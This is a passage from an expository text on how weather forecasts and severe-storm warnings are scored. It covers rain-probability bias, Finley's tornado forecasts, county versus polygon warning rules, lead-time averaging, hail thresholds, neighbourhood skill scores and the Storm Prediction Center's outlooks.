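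Later data show that the bias did not come from the definition. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) examined the company's forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010, using the same 12-hour window and again counting measurable rain as the event. For forecasts made one day ahead, the bias had fallen from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in the warm half of the year but risen from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cool half. In *TWC Central*, their table for seven states around Ohio and Missouri, rain followed 18% of the 20% forecasts, compared with 17% in *TWC Southeast* and 16% in *TWC West*. These figures combine forecasts from one to nine days ahead and leave out same-day forecasts, so they are not directly comparable with the 5.5%. Still, if the old gap had come from a different threshold or place, it should have remained until the company or the scorers changed their definition. Some mixture of software and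 policy is the more likely cause, but the published evidence does not show how much each contributed.

Silver's other complaint was that the company avoided forecasts of exactly 50%, which might seem indecisive, and rounded them to 40% or 60%. The earlier data support this only for the more distant days. Eight and nine days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance 6,388 times and a 50% chance 200 times. In same-day forecasts, it gave 50% more often than either 40% or 60%. The distant forecasts came from the computer with almost no human editing, so the shortage of 50% forecasts came from the automatic guidance rather than a forecaster's judgment.

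The wet bias attracted attention but barely affected the company's score. If the company had announced 5.5% whenever it announced a 20% chance of rain for the same day, its average Brier score would have improved from 0.095 to 0.089. Someone who looked only at the average score would have had little reason to suspect that more than a quarter of the forecasts overstated the chance of rain nearly fourfold.

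## Tornado and hail warnings: which area, what size, whose report

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which ran the national weather service at the time, made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day Finley classed the conditions in each district as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. These forecasts had no percentages. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results for March to May into one table:

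| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published the results, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert saw a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of a tornado and forecasts of no tornado as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), a directive on scoring forecasts, still warns staff about this problem. If gusts stay below 20 knots 80% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts light winds is right 80% of the time but has no skill.

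Finley also scored a forecast of conditions "favorable" for tornadoes as a prediction that at least one funnel cloud would pass through the district during the period. Such conditions can last all afternoon without producing a tornado, so some of the 72 false alarms in his table may have been accurate descriptions of the weather.

### Correct "no" forecasts

Observers can count tornadoes, but they can count occasions without a tornado only after someone divides the map and the calendar into units. If Finley had added 18 districts where tornadoes never occur and called them all unfavorable for tornadoes, he would have made another 2,803 correct forecasts. His accuracy would have risen to 98.3% without any improvement in his forecasts of actual tornadoes.

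Smaller units change the other numbers too. Suppose we cut each district into quarters, and any district with a tornado has it in only one quarter. A "favorable" forecast for a district now counts as four forecasts, so each of the 28 hits becomes one hit and three false alarms, and each of the 72 false alarms becomes four.

| Unit | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct "no" | Accuracy | Share of tornado forecasts that were false alarms |
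|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2,680 | 96.6% | 72% |
| Quarter of a district | 28 | 372 | 23 | 10,789 | 96.5% | 93% |

The forecasts and the tornadoes are the same in both rows. The person who never forecasts a tornado now scores 99.5%.

In 1887 a meteorologist named Curtis scored Finley's tornado forecasts for June 1885 using the original districts, then again after merging neighbouring ones. Murphy reports that Curtis used a ratio proposed by Gilbert, the number of hits divided by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both. The ratio was 0.21 for the original districts and 0.40 for the merged ones. Curtis concluded that fixed districts were the wrong unit and suggested placing a card, 400 by 600 miles to scale, on each day's weather map wherever tornadoes seemed likely.

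The problem becomes extreme on a modern grid. Stumpf describes a scoring method that treats every square kilometre in every minute as a separate event. The contiguous United States would have about eleven billion such events a day, and nearly all of them would be correct "no" forecasts.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, compared how often forecasters warn when there is a tornado and when there isn't. This required a count of non-tornadoes, so they assumed that a tornado occurs in one of every ten situations in which forecasters consider a warning. They call this value arbitrary and say it affects the size of their results but not the pattern.

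### Detection, false alarms and lead time

The usual scores for warnings leave out the correct "no" forecasts. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that had no tornado:

Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses)

False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

Finley's detection rate was 28/51, or 55%, and his false alarm ratio was 72/100, or 72%. A forecaster can improve either score by making the other worse. Permanent warnings for the whole country would detect every tornado, and a forecaster who warned only when a tornado was already in view would have almost no false alarms. Gilbert's ratio, now called the critical success index, penalizes both kinds of error and gives Finley 28/123, or 23%. Scores that also count correct "no" forecasts can be much higher. CAWCR's *Finley (1884)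 Tornado Forecasts* gives 36% and 52% for two of them.

The National Weather Service uses a list of tornadoes to calculate detection and a list of warnings to calculate false alarms. If three tornadoes form inside one warned area, it counts three detected tornadoes but only one successful warning.

Its third measure, lead time, is the time between the warning and the tornado's arrival. If the warning comes late or not at all, someone has to decide what number to enter.

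### From whole counties to drawn polygons

The National Weather Service adopted something like Curtis's movable district 120 years later. Until October 1, 2007, its local offices issued tornado warnings for whole counties. Since then, they have drawn a polygon around the area the storm is likely to cross. Waters, in *Verification of National Weather Service Warnings Using Geographic Information Systems*, explains that the polygon was meant to highlight the main threat rather than an entire county. According to Claims Journal (2017), forecasters could also leave out parts of a county that faced no severe weather, which reduced false alarms.

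The National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2009) sets out both scoring rules, which differ in more than the shape of the area:

| | County rule, until September 2007 | Polygon rule, from October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | Each county named in the warning | The area inside the polygon |
| Successful warning | A tornado anywhere in the county while the warning is valid | A tornado inside the polygon while the warning is valid |
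| False alarm | No tornado in the county in that time | No tornado in the polygon in that time |
| Detected tornado | Yes or no, separately for each county the tornado enters | The share of the tornado's minutes spent inside a valid warning |
| Missed tornado | No valid warning while the tornado is in the county | Every minute outside a valid warning counts as missed |
| Lead time | From the warning to the first report in the county, or zero if the warning is late or missing | Calculated for every minute and averaged, with zero for each unwarned minute |

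Under the county rule, one tornado that crossed three counties counted as three tornadoes. Brotzge (2013) describes a record of 18,763 tornado warnings and 7,019 tornadoes in five years, but both were counted by county, so neither figure is the number of storms.

The polygon rule requires the tornado's position at every minute, which is usually unknown. The directive therefore assumes that the tornado moved in a straight line at constant speed between the first and last positions in the official record. If the real path curved, the calculation may place the tornado outside the polygon when it was actually inside.

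### One storm under both rules

At 5:00 p.m. an office issues a tornado warning that lasts until 5:45. A tornado touches down in Adams County at 5:12, crosses into Baker County at 5:22 and lifts after 5:31.

Under the county rule, the office has issued three warnings, one each for Adams, Baker and neighbouring Clark County. The warnings for Adams and Baker succeed, and the one for Clark is a false alarm. There are also two tornadoes, one in Adams and one in Baker, and both count as detected. The lead times are 12 and 22 minutes, an average of 17.

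Under the polygon rule, the office issues one warning, for a polygon covering parts of the three counties. The tornado turns and is outside the polygon from 5:27 onward, but the warning still counts as a success. Of the 20 one-minute points on the tornado's path, 15 lie inside the polygon, so detection is 75%. The lead time rises from 12 minutes at the first point to 26 at the fifteenth, and the last five points get zero, so the average over all 20 is 14.25 minutes.

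| | County rule | Polygon rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 3 | 1 |
| False alarm ratio | 33% | 0% |
| Detection | 100% | 75% |
| Average lead time | 17 minutes | 14.25 minutes |

The forecaster had the same information and issued the warning at the same time in both cases, and people at the point of touchdown had 12 minutes to take cover. The polygon rule does not always give fewer false alarms. If the tornado had formed in Adams County just outside the polygon and stayed there, the county rule would have recorded a successful warning, while the polygon rule would have recorded both a false alarm and a miss.

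If the tornado had stayed inside the polygon to the end, its average lead time under the polygon rule would have been 21.5 minutes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that if a tornado has a warning from the start, each extra minute on the ground adds 30 seconds to its average lead time. Long-lived tornadoes therefore improve the score even when the warning comes no earlier.

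The official descriptions differ on how to combine tornadoes into a national average. The 2009 directive specifies averaging over all one-minute points, which gives long-lasting tornadoes more weight. Bewley and colleagues describe averaging within each tornado first, then across tornadoes. For detection, Brooks and Correia found that weighting every minute equally gives a result about five percentage points higher than weighting every tornado equally.

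Simple before-and-after comparisons of false alarm rates are unreliable when the unit being counted changes. Claims Journal reports a national false alarm rate of about 76% in the ten years before a tornado destroyed much of Greensburg, Kansas, in May 2007, and about 73% in the ten years after. The earlier rate is mostly a share of warned counties and the later one mostly a share of warning polygons, so the three-point drop doesn't show that forecasters got better at recognizing tornadoes.

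Brooks and Correia joined the two records by using only information defined the same way in both. They ignored the minute-by-minute data and asked whether a warning was in effect when the tornado touched down, and for how long it had been. Forecasters gave advance warning, by this definition, of 66% of tornadoes in 2006, 68% in 2007 and 67% in 2008, with no visible break from the change of rule.

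### A missed tornado as zero minutes

The weather service counts missed tornadoes as zero minutes in its average lead time. Erickson and Brooks (2007), in *Societal Aspects of Tornado Warnings*, checked how much this affected the apparent improvement between 1986 and 2004. With the zeros included, the average rose from about 5 minutes to about 13. When they counted only tornadoes with a positive lead time, the average stayed at around 18.5 minutes for the whole period.

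The two results fit together because a zero adds nothing to the total but still adds a tornado to the count:

average with zeros = share of tornadoes warned in advance × average lead time of those tornadoes

According to Brooks and Correia's yearly table, 26.2% of tornadoes had an advance warning in 1986 and 68.5% in 2004. Multiplying each share by a constant lead time of 18.5 minutes gives averages of 4.8 and 12.7 minutes, which matches the rise in the official average. Forecasters were warning of many more tornadoes by 2004, but they were not warning of them any earlier.

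Erickson and Brooks put detection at about 75% by the end of the period, which would imply a lead time of almost 14 minutes. The difference is probably due to late warnings. In 2004, 7.4% of tornadoes were already on the ground when the first warning came, and under the official county rule, these counted as detected. Including them brings detection to 75.9%. Whether to count late warnings has mattered more since then because they have become more common. In 2016, detection was 50% with only advance warnings and 64% with late ones included.

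A reader who sees an average lead time of 13 minutes will probably expect about 13 minutes between a warning and a tornado. In 2004, tornadoes typically had either a longer warning than that or none. This is a good reason to publish the share of tornadoes that were warned separately from the average lead time of those warnings.

But an average that leaves out missed tornadoes has a serious fault as a target, because it can fall when warnings improve. Suppose an office warns of five tornadoes 20 minutes ahead and misses another five. Its average is 10 minutes if misses count as zero and 20 if they are left out. The next year it again warns of five tornadoes 20 minutes ahead, but it also warns of three others 4 minutes ahead and misses only two. The average with zeros rises to 11.2 minutes. The average without them falls to 14, although three more communities had a chance to take shelter. An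 office that wanted to protect this score would do best to issue no warning for a tornado it spotted late.

### Hail: how many reports, and how large

A severe thunderstorm warning covers large hail and damaging wind, and many people can report hail from the same storm. Under the county rule, the National Weather Service treated hail or wind reports from the same county as duplicates if they were less than 10 miles and 15 minutes apart, and used only the first. It dropped this rule when it moved to polygons, so six hail reports from one town could count as one event in September 2007 and as six in October. If the storm had a warning, the six reports now give it up to six times the weight in the detection score, so well-observed storms affect the average more than storms over sparsely populated areas.

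Under the old rule, a second hail report from the same county could usually be left off the list of events. The rule had exceptions for deaths, injuries, expensive damage, very large hail, and any report that was the only one to verify a warning. A second report therefore stayed on the list if the office needed it to keep a warning from counting as a false alarm.

The directive also lets staff choose which events verify which warnings. Under one method, only a tornado verifies a tornado warning, while under another, severe hail or wind also verifies it. A tornado warning followed by baseball-sized hail but no tornado is a false alarm under the first method and a success under the second.

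In January 2010 the weather service raised the size at which hail counts as severe from 0.75 inch (19 mm) to 1 inch (25 mm) nationwide. Smaller hail seldom does serious damage to property, and the agency worried that frequent warnings for it would lead people to ignore warnings. A storm expected to produce 0.8-inch hail and no damaging wind needed a warning in 2009 but not in 2010, so the change was bound to reduce the number of warnings.

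Its effect on the scores is less obvious. Suppose an office issues 100 hail warnings in a season. Thirty of the storms drop hail of at least 1 inch, another 30 drop hail between 0.75 and 1 inch, and 40 drop smaller hail or none. The office also misses 10 storms with hail of at least 1 inch and 20 with hail between the two sizes. The table counts one event per storm. Its last row assumes that forecasters adapt to the new threshold by issuing only half of the warnings. They correctly drop the warnings for 25 storms with hail between the two sizes and 22 with smaller hail or none, but wrongly drop those for 3 storms with hail of at least 1 inch.

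| Threshold and behaviour | Warnings | False alarm ratio | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 inch | 100 | 40% | 67% |
| 1 inch, same warnings | 100 | 70% | 75% |
| 1 inch, forecasters adapt | 50 | 46% | 68% |

In this invented season, the public gets half as many warnings and the scores barely change. The middle row shows the scores a researcher would get by applying the new threshold to the old warnings. Joining the two periods this way is unfair to forecasters, because it counts warnings they were required to issue as false alarms. Working out which old warnings they would still have issued under the new threshold is much harder than deleting the smaller hail from the old reports, because a warning issued in 2009 doesn't show whether the forecaster expected 0.8 inch or 2 inches.

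Whether hail is recorded as meeting the new threshold also depends on how people measure it. Few observers have a ruler ready, so most compare the stones with coins or balls. By convention, quarter-size hail is recorded as 1 inch, although a US quarter is only 0.955 inch across. A stone that wide is therefore recorded as meeting the threshold even though it is slightly too small.

### Reports and the people who make them

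No national network of instruments records tornadoes the way rain gauges record rain, without anyone watching. According to *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, published by the weather service's parent agency, NOAA, the official scores compare warnings with sightings by weather spotters and surveys of storm damage. The 2022 directive's reason for relying on people is that some tornadoes and flash floods would otherwise go unreported.

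Finley knew about this weakness and considered the 1884 experiment's more than 800 reporting stations too few for the territory. Three years later another critic, Hazen, objected that observers may not have reported every tornado and that it was hard to tell tornadoes from other destructive storms. Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* gave partial credit for tornadoes near the edge of a district or just outside it, and counted other destructive storms with less weight. This method gave a success rate of 49% for the June 1885 forecasts, which had scored 0.21 by Gilbert's ratio.

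Unreported tornadoes raise an office's recorded false alarm ratio. Suppose two equally skilled offices each issue 100 tornado warnings, and a tornado occurs in 40 of each office's warned areas, so both have a true false alarm ratio of 60%. If people near the first office report 80% of the tornadoes, it will have 32 recorded successes and a recorded false alarm ratio of 68%. If the second office serves open rangeland where people report only half, its recorded ratio will be 80%, a 12-point difference due entirely to having fewer observers.

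Detection may be biased in the other direction. Under-reporting does not bias this score if observers miss warned and unwarned tornadoes equally often. But a warning makes people watch the sky, and it gives the local office a reason to call around for reports afterward. Suppose forecasters warn of 60 out of 100 tornadoes, and 90% of the warned tornadoes but only 60% of the unwarned ones are recorded. The list then has 54 warned and 24 unwarned tornadoes, and detection appears to be 69% instead of 60%. The simple correction for observation errors described earlier would not work here, because the forecast affects whether a tornado is recorded.

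Changes in reporting over time can also be mistaken for changes in the weather. Carlson says the Storm Prediction Center, the weather service's national office for severe storms, can use social media posts to help confirm storms. A weak tornado that nobody would have recorded in 1986 may now appear in several videos. If forecasters are less likely to warn of weak tornadoes, recording more of them will lower the detection rate even when the forecasters are as good as before.

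Surveyors estimate a tornado's wind speed from the damage it caused, then assign a rating from 0 to 5 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, so a violent tornado that crosses only bare fields may get a low rating. Brooks and Correia found that, for many years after 2000, forecasters gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3, compared with 60–70% of those rated 0 or 1. Stronger tornadoes are probably easier to recognize on radar, but the ratings also partly depend on whether there was anything to damage.

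A thunderstorm gust counts as severe at 58 mph (50 knots) or more. Most gust reports are estimates by observers, who tend to guess too high. An observer who overestimates by a quarter would report a 47 mph gust as about 59 mph. The warning would then be scored as a success, but it would have been scored as a false alarm if an instrument had measured the gust at the same spot.

Reports are also imprecise about place and time. Stumpf's grid method allows for this by spreading each tornado report over a distance such as 5 km. That is large compared with the few hundred metres that can decide, under a polygon rule, whether a minute of the tornado counts as warned.

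### Targets and results up to 2025

The weather service must report all three measures to Congress each year. Bewley and colleagues give its current goals as detection of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. It met the false alarm goal in nine of the twelve fiscal years up to 2022 but has not met either of the other two since fiscal year 2011.

Brooks and Correia found a sharp break in U.S. tornado warnings in 2012. The usual length of a warning fell from 45 to 30 minutes. The share of tornadoes with an advance warning dropped from 70% in 2011 to 53% in 2013, and the average lead time for those tornadoes fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986 to 2011 to 15.6 minutes in the following five years. The most likely explanation is a deliberate change. Tornadoes killed hundreds of people in the United States in the spring of 2011, many of them in Joplin,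 Missouri, and reviews of the disasters called for fewer false alarms. Forecasters then seem to have required more evidence before issuing a warning.

If we combine these figures and count missed tornadoes as zero minutes, the average lead time fell from about 12.4 minutes in the four years before 2012 to about 8.3 minutes from 2012 to 2016. More than half of the drop came from tornadoes that no longer had an advance warning, and the rest came from later warnings.

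Brooks and Correia argue that forecasters had not become less skilled. Forecasters who demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning will have fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes, even if they are just as good at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. In Brooks and Correia's model, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point under the conditions of 2008–2011 also lowered the detection rate by about two points, which agrees with what happened. By comparison, scores for severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, hardly changed in 2012. The three official goals don't account for the trade-off between false alarms and detection.

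The national lead time also combines weak and strong tornadoes, whose lead times differ greatly. About 97% of tornadoes since 2008 have been rated 0 to 2. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has met its 13-minute lead-time goal since 2008 for tornadoes rated 3 or higher, which cause most tornado deaths.

The evaluators also found that the published lead times don't match the definition on the public website, which is the time from the warning to the tornado. Since fiscal year 2008, the weather service has instead calculated the minute-by-minute average described above. This gives a result 0.85 minutes, or 12%, higher, which implies an official average of about 8 minutes and a true initial lead time of about 7. The evaluators found no document explaining why the agency changed the calculation.

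The published definition and the official calculation give different lead times for a tornado near Dallas on December 13, 2022. The tornado was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. By the published definition, the lead time was zero. The official calculation divided the tornado's path into 17 one-minute points. The first seven had no warning and got zero, and the other ten got lead times from 0 to 9 minutes. The total was 45 minutes, for an average of 2.65 minutes per point. This is a reasonable average for people along the whole path, but it is not the lead time the website described.

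Outsiders would have trouble finding this mismatch. The 2009 directive included the full matching rules, but the 2022 version refers readers to a website instead. Bewley and colleagues note that the internal guide with the lead-time calculation is not public.

In May 2025 NOAA agreed to review both the public definition and the choice of lead-time measure. Seven months later IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a summary by the institute that carried out the evaluation, still called the public figures confusing. NOAA's reply also mentions preparations for "Threats-in-Motion", a system that would move the warned area with the storm. If the boundary shifts every minute, the agency will have to decide again what counts as one warning. The false alarm ratios published since 2007 may then be as hard to compare with the new ones as the county figures are with the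 polygon figures.

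## Storms forecast in nearly the right place

A tornado that touches down just outside a warning polygon counts against the forecaster twice, as a false alarm and as a miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It also affects computer models, which divide the map into cells, some only a kilometre wide, and calculate the weather in each one. A model may predict a thunderstorm of the right size and strength at the right hour but place it one cell away. Anyone who compares the forecast with the observations cell by cell will count two errors.

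Suppose a model forecasts rain only in cell 4 of a row of 20 cells, and rain falls only in cell 5. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the squared error is 1 in each of those two cells and 0 in the rest, for a total of 2. A forecast of no rain anywhere is wrong only in cell 5, so its total is 1. The forecast that placed the storm one cell away gets twice the penalty of the one that missed it completely. A forecast of rain only in cell 8 also gets 2, so the score doesn't distinguish an error of one cell from an error of three.

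This is an event mismatch. Most meteorologists who see a thunderstorm on a model's map expect a storm somewhere around there, but the score requires one in that exact grid cell. Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, warn against taking such detail literally at scales where the weather is unpredictable. They also quote an earlier finding that grid cells smaller than 10–15 km make forecasts more realistic but do not necessarily improve their scores. A model with larger cells may avoid the penalty because the forecast storm and the real one can fall in the same cell.

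### Comparing neighbourhoods

Roberts and Lean's solution is to compare small areas instead of single cells. They choose a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain in six hours, and mark every cell that reaches it, once for the forecast and once for the radar observations. Around each cell they draw a square window and calculate the share of its cells that are wet. If Pf is that share in the forecast and Po the share in the observations, the fractions skill score is

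FSS = 1 − Σ(Pf − Po)² / (ΣPf² + ΣPo²)

where Σ means the sum over all windows. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can have, which it reaches when no window contains both forecast and observed rain. The score is therefore 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap at all.

Suppose each window in the row of 20 cells is three cells wide. The forecast rain in cell 4 gives a share of 1/3 in the windows centred on cells 3, 4 and 5. The observed rain in cell 5 gives the same share in the windows centred on cells 4, 5 and 6. The shares differ only at cells 3 and 6, so the numerator is 2/9. The denominator is 6/9, so the score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

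| Forecast (rain fell in cell 5) | Total squared error | FSS, 1 cell | FSS, 3 cells | FSS, 5 cells | FSS, 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in cell 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Rain in cell 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| No rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near miss now scores higher than the far one, and the forecast of no rain scores zero. Away from the edges of the row, a forecast that misplaces the storm by D cells scores 1 − D/n in windows n cells wide, if n is at least D. The score is one half when the window is twice as wide as the displacement.

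Roberts and Lean found the same relation for a narrow band of rain on a large map. They treat this width as the smallest scale at which a forecast is useful, unless a user has other requirements. Their exact target score is halfway between a random forecast's score and a perfect score, which is 0.505 if rain covers 1% of the map.

They tested the method on versions of the UK Met Office's model with cells 12, 4 and 1 km wide, using ten days of summer showers and thunderstorms in 2003 and 2004. The 1-km version scored best at scales above about 10–15 km. It reached the target in windows of about 40–70 km, some 10–20 km narrower than the 12-km version needed. Under the rule that the window is twice the displacement, this corresponds to storms misplaced by roughly 20–35 km. The 4-km version was little better than the 12-km one.

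Mittermaier and Roberts (2011) report in *The potential for long-term monitoring of precipitation forecasts against radar data* that the Met Office regularly uses the score to compare models with different cell sizes.

Roberts and Lean sometimes replaced the fixed threshold with a percentile, for example by marking the wettest 5% of cells in both the forecast and the observations. This removes the effect of any general tendency to forecast too much or too little rain, which helps in judging whether the rain is in the right place. But it also changes the event, so a model that predicts half the real rainfall everywhere can get a perfect score for the wettest 5% of cells, although it would have failed to warn of a flood.

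### How wide should the window be?

A wide enough window rewards vague forecasts. If the window covers the whole map from every cell, any forecast with the right number of wet cells scores 1, even if it scatters them at random. Well before that point, the score barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. In a much longer row with windows 31 cells wide, the storm misplaced by one cell would score 0.97 and the one misplaced by three cells would score 0.90. A developer who chose the window after seeing the results could make almost any model look good.

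The tolerance applies only to place. A forecast with too much rain still loses points, because its shares are too large in every window. Roberts and Lean show that a model with twice the observed wet area cannot score above 0.8 over the whole map, and one with ten times the area cannot score above about 0.2.

The usual reply to the objection is that the forecast's purpose should determine how far off the location can be. For someone managing a river's flood defences, rain on either side of a hill may have the same effect if both sides drain into the river. The organizer of an outdoor concert needs a much smaller window. Roberts and Lean suggest that running a 1-km model might be a waste of resources for forecasts at a scale of 100 km but worthwhile for flood prediction at 50 km. They plot the score against window width so users can look up the scale they need.

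I would add that this works only if the scorer fixes the distance in advance and publishes it.

The scorer must also state the matching rule, because neighbourhood methods differ in what they count as a good forecast. Ebert, in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, contrasts the fractions skill score, which compares the forecast and observed frequency of rain in the window, with an older method that compares the average amount. A forecast of light rain throughout the window could match the average amount from one violent shower but get the frequency of heavy rain wrong.

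### Two probabilities with the same name

Forecasters also use windows to produce probabilities. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions to get a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, and then combine the results around each point. Schwartz and Sobash (2017), in *Generating probabilistic forecasts from convection-allowing ensembles using neighborhood approaches*, found that researchers had used "neighbourhood" methods to calculate two different quantities. One is the average chance of the event at points in the window, and the other is the chance that it happens anywhere in the window. Some researchers confused the two, and others said only that they had applied a neighbourhood approach.

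Schwartz's slides from the same year, *Ensemble forecast verification*, illustrate the difference with one model run. The window has 21 cells, and 8 of them reach the threshold. The average over the window is 8/21, or 38%, but the probability of the event happening anywhere in the window is 100%, because at least one cell reaches the threshold. For an ensemble, the forecaster calculates one of these two probabilities for each run and averages the results.

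Widening the window smooths the average, which may go up or down, but the chance of the event happening somewhere in it can only rise or stay the same. This distinction between a point and an area confused rain forecasters in the 1970s.

Suppose six of ten model runs produce a storm in a window of 21 cells, and each storm covers seven cells. The average chance of a storm at a given cell is 0.6 × 7/21 = 20%, and the chance of a storm anywhere in the window is 60%. If both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and every cell is equally likely to be hit, then on 100 such days a storm reaches the central cell about 20 times and some part of the window about 60 times.

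| Forecast | Scored against | Event happens | Calibration gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Storm at the central cell | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 20% | Storm anywhere in the window | 60% | 40 points too low | 0.40 |
| 60% | Storm anywhere in the window | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% | Storm at the central cell | 20% | 40 points too high | 0.32 |

Both wrong pairings score worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A researcher who saw only the second row would conclude that the ensemble badly underestimated the chance of storms, and might mistakenly triple its probabilities.

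Schwartz and Sobash found that, with real forecasts, the choice between the two methods could produce statistically significant differences in conclusions about a model's performance. Yes-or-no forecasts have a similar problem. *A comparison of methods used to populate neighborhood-based contingency tables* examines three ways to count hits, misses and false alarms within a window. The three methods led to significantly different conclusions, and two of them defined the event inconsistently.

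### Severe weather within 25 miles

The Storm Prediction Center builds a distance tolerance into its daily outlooks, which are contour maps of the chance of tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind. The center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* defines each percentage as the chance of severe weather within 25 miles (40 km) of any point, so a tornado 20 miles from that point counts as a "yes".

The Storm Prediction Center forecasts severe weather within 25 miles of a point because severe weather at an exact point is so rare, according to its *SPC Probabilistic Outlook Information*. Even within 25 miles, the normal daily chance of a tornado peaks at slightly above 2% in the most tornado-prone parts of the country, so a 15% tornado outlook is a serious forecast.

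The chance that a tornado hits a particular house is far lower. A circle with a 25-mile radius covers about 5,100 square kilometres. If one tornado damages a strip 10 km long and 200 m wide within that circle, the strip covers 2 square kilometres, so the chance that it includes a given house in the circle is about 1 in 2,500. With a 15% chance of such a tornado, the risk to the house is about 1 in 17,000. As with rain, the chance of a tornado somewhere in the whole 15% area is higher than 15%. It would be 80% if the area had room for ten separate circles with independent tornadoes.

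The centre began experimental probability outlooks in March 1999, and its staff designed the scoring method at the same time. Kay and Brooks, in *Verification of Probabilistic Severe Storm Forecasts at the SPC*, describe placing storm reports on a grid of boxes 80 km wide, each with roughly the area of a circle with a 25-mile radius. A box is about a quarter larger than the circle, at 6,400 square kilometres, so it catches some reports that the circle would miss. For isolated tornadoes, this could make a correct 10% forecast look two or three percentage points too low.

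From March to December 1999, the forecasts were slightly too low at small probabilities and too high at 15% and above. Kay and Brooks considered this a quick success for forecasters who were new to expressing uncertainty about severe storms as percentages.

The most detailed later study, *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* (Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, 2018), scored 2,922 same-day outlooks from 2009 to 2016 and counted a "yes" at every grid point within 40 km of a report. This follows the official definition more closely than boxes do, but it still depends on people reporting the storms.

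Herman and colleagues had to decide how to read the map between two contours. On a wind outlook, a town halfway between the 5% and 15% lines could have a forecast of 5%, the value of the last line crossed, or about 10%, if the chance rises smoothly between the lines. They scored both readings. Their skill score is the proportion by which a forecast's Brier score improves on the score from always forecasting the normal frequency for that place and date.

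| Hazard | Skill, stepped | Skill, smooth | Calibration, stepped | Calibration, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 0.049 | 0.059 | Too low at 5% and above | Slightly too high at low values, slightly too low at high values |
| Hail | 0.076 | 0.096 | Fairly good | Too high except at the top |
| Wind | 0.093 | 0.130 | Fairly good, but too high at 60% | Too high except at the top |

The smooth reading never lowers a probability, so it makes the tornado probabilities look less underestimated and the wind and hail probabilities look too high. Its skill scores are still higher for all three hazards, because places nearer the next contour tended to have more severe weather, and this information outweighed the loss of calibration. The improvement did not come from the smooth version's much finer grid, since scores changed by 0.001 or less for forecasts with a single contour, where only the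 grid differed.

Here the event is clear but the stated probability is ambiguous, so two people using the same maps and storm reports may disagree about whether the probabilities in the wind outlooks are well calibrated or too high.

The tornado results are also disputed. Under the stepped reading, Herman and colleagues found a tornado report within 40 km more than 10% of the time when the forecast was 5%. Three members of the centre's staff, Dean, Thompson and Smith, examined the tornado outlooks from 2006 to 2017 in *Relating Convective Mode Information to SPC Tornado Outlook Verification* (2018) and called them "generally statistically reliable". They compared the stated probability with the average share of the forecast area that had tornadoes nearby.

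The two studies covered different years, but the unit of counting may also explain part of their disagreement. For example, if one outlook has a 5% area of 10 grid points and no tornadoes, and another has a 5% area of 100 points, 10 of them near a tornado, the average coverage of the two outlooks is (0% + 10%) / 2 = 5%, exactly as forecast. Pooling the points, as Herman and colleagues did, gives 10/110, or 9%, which makes the same forecasts look too low. Dean and colleagues found that most 2% and 5% outlooks had less coverage than forecast while a few had much more, a pattern that can make the two averages differ.

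### The 2026 change to the outlooks

Until 2026 the outlooks also had a hatched area where the chance of an especially severe event within 25 miles was at least 10%. Such events included tornadoes rated 2 or higher, hail at least 2 inches across and gusts of at least 75 mph. The map did not show a 6% chance, so the forecast was scored as either 0 or 10%. Herman and colleagues found that these forecasts had almost no skill for wind and hail and a little for tornadoes, and noted that the lack of intermediate values put the forecasters at a disadvantage.

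The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* (2026) announced that three "conditional intensity groups" would replace the label for the hatched area. The groups describe how strong the storms are likely to be *if* severe weather occurs. The new format began on March 3, according to FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026).

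For example, forecasters may estimate a 5% chance of a tornado within 25 miles and a 40% chance that a tornado, if one occurs, will be strong. The overall chance of a strong tornado is then 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, which is too low for the old hatching, but the new map can still show the higher intensity. The agency also added 75% and 90% contours for wind, and more thresholds, starting at 2%, to its separate data files on especially severe weather.

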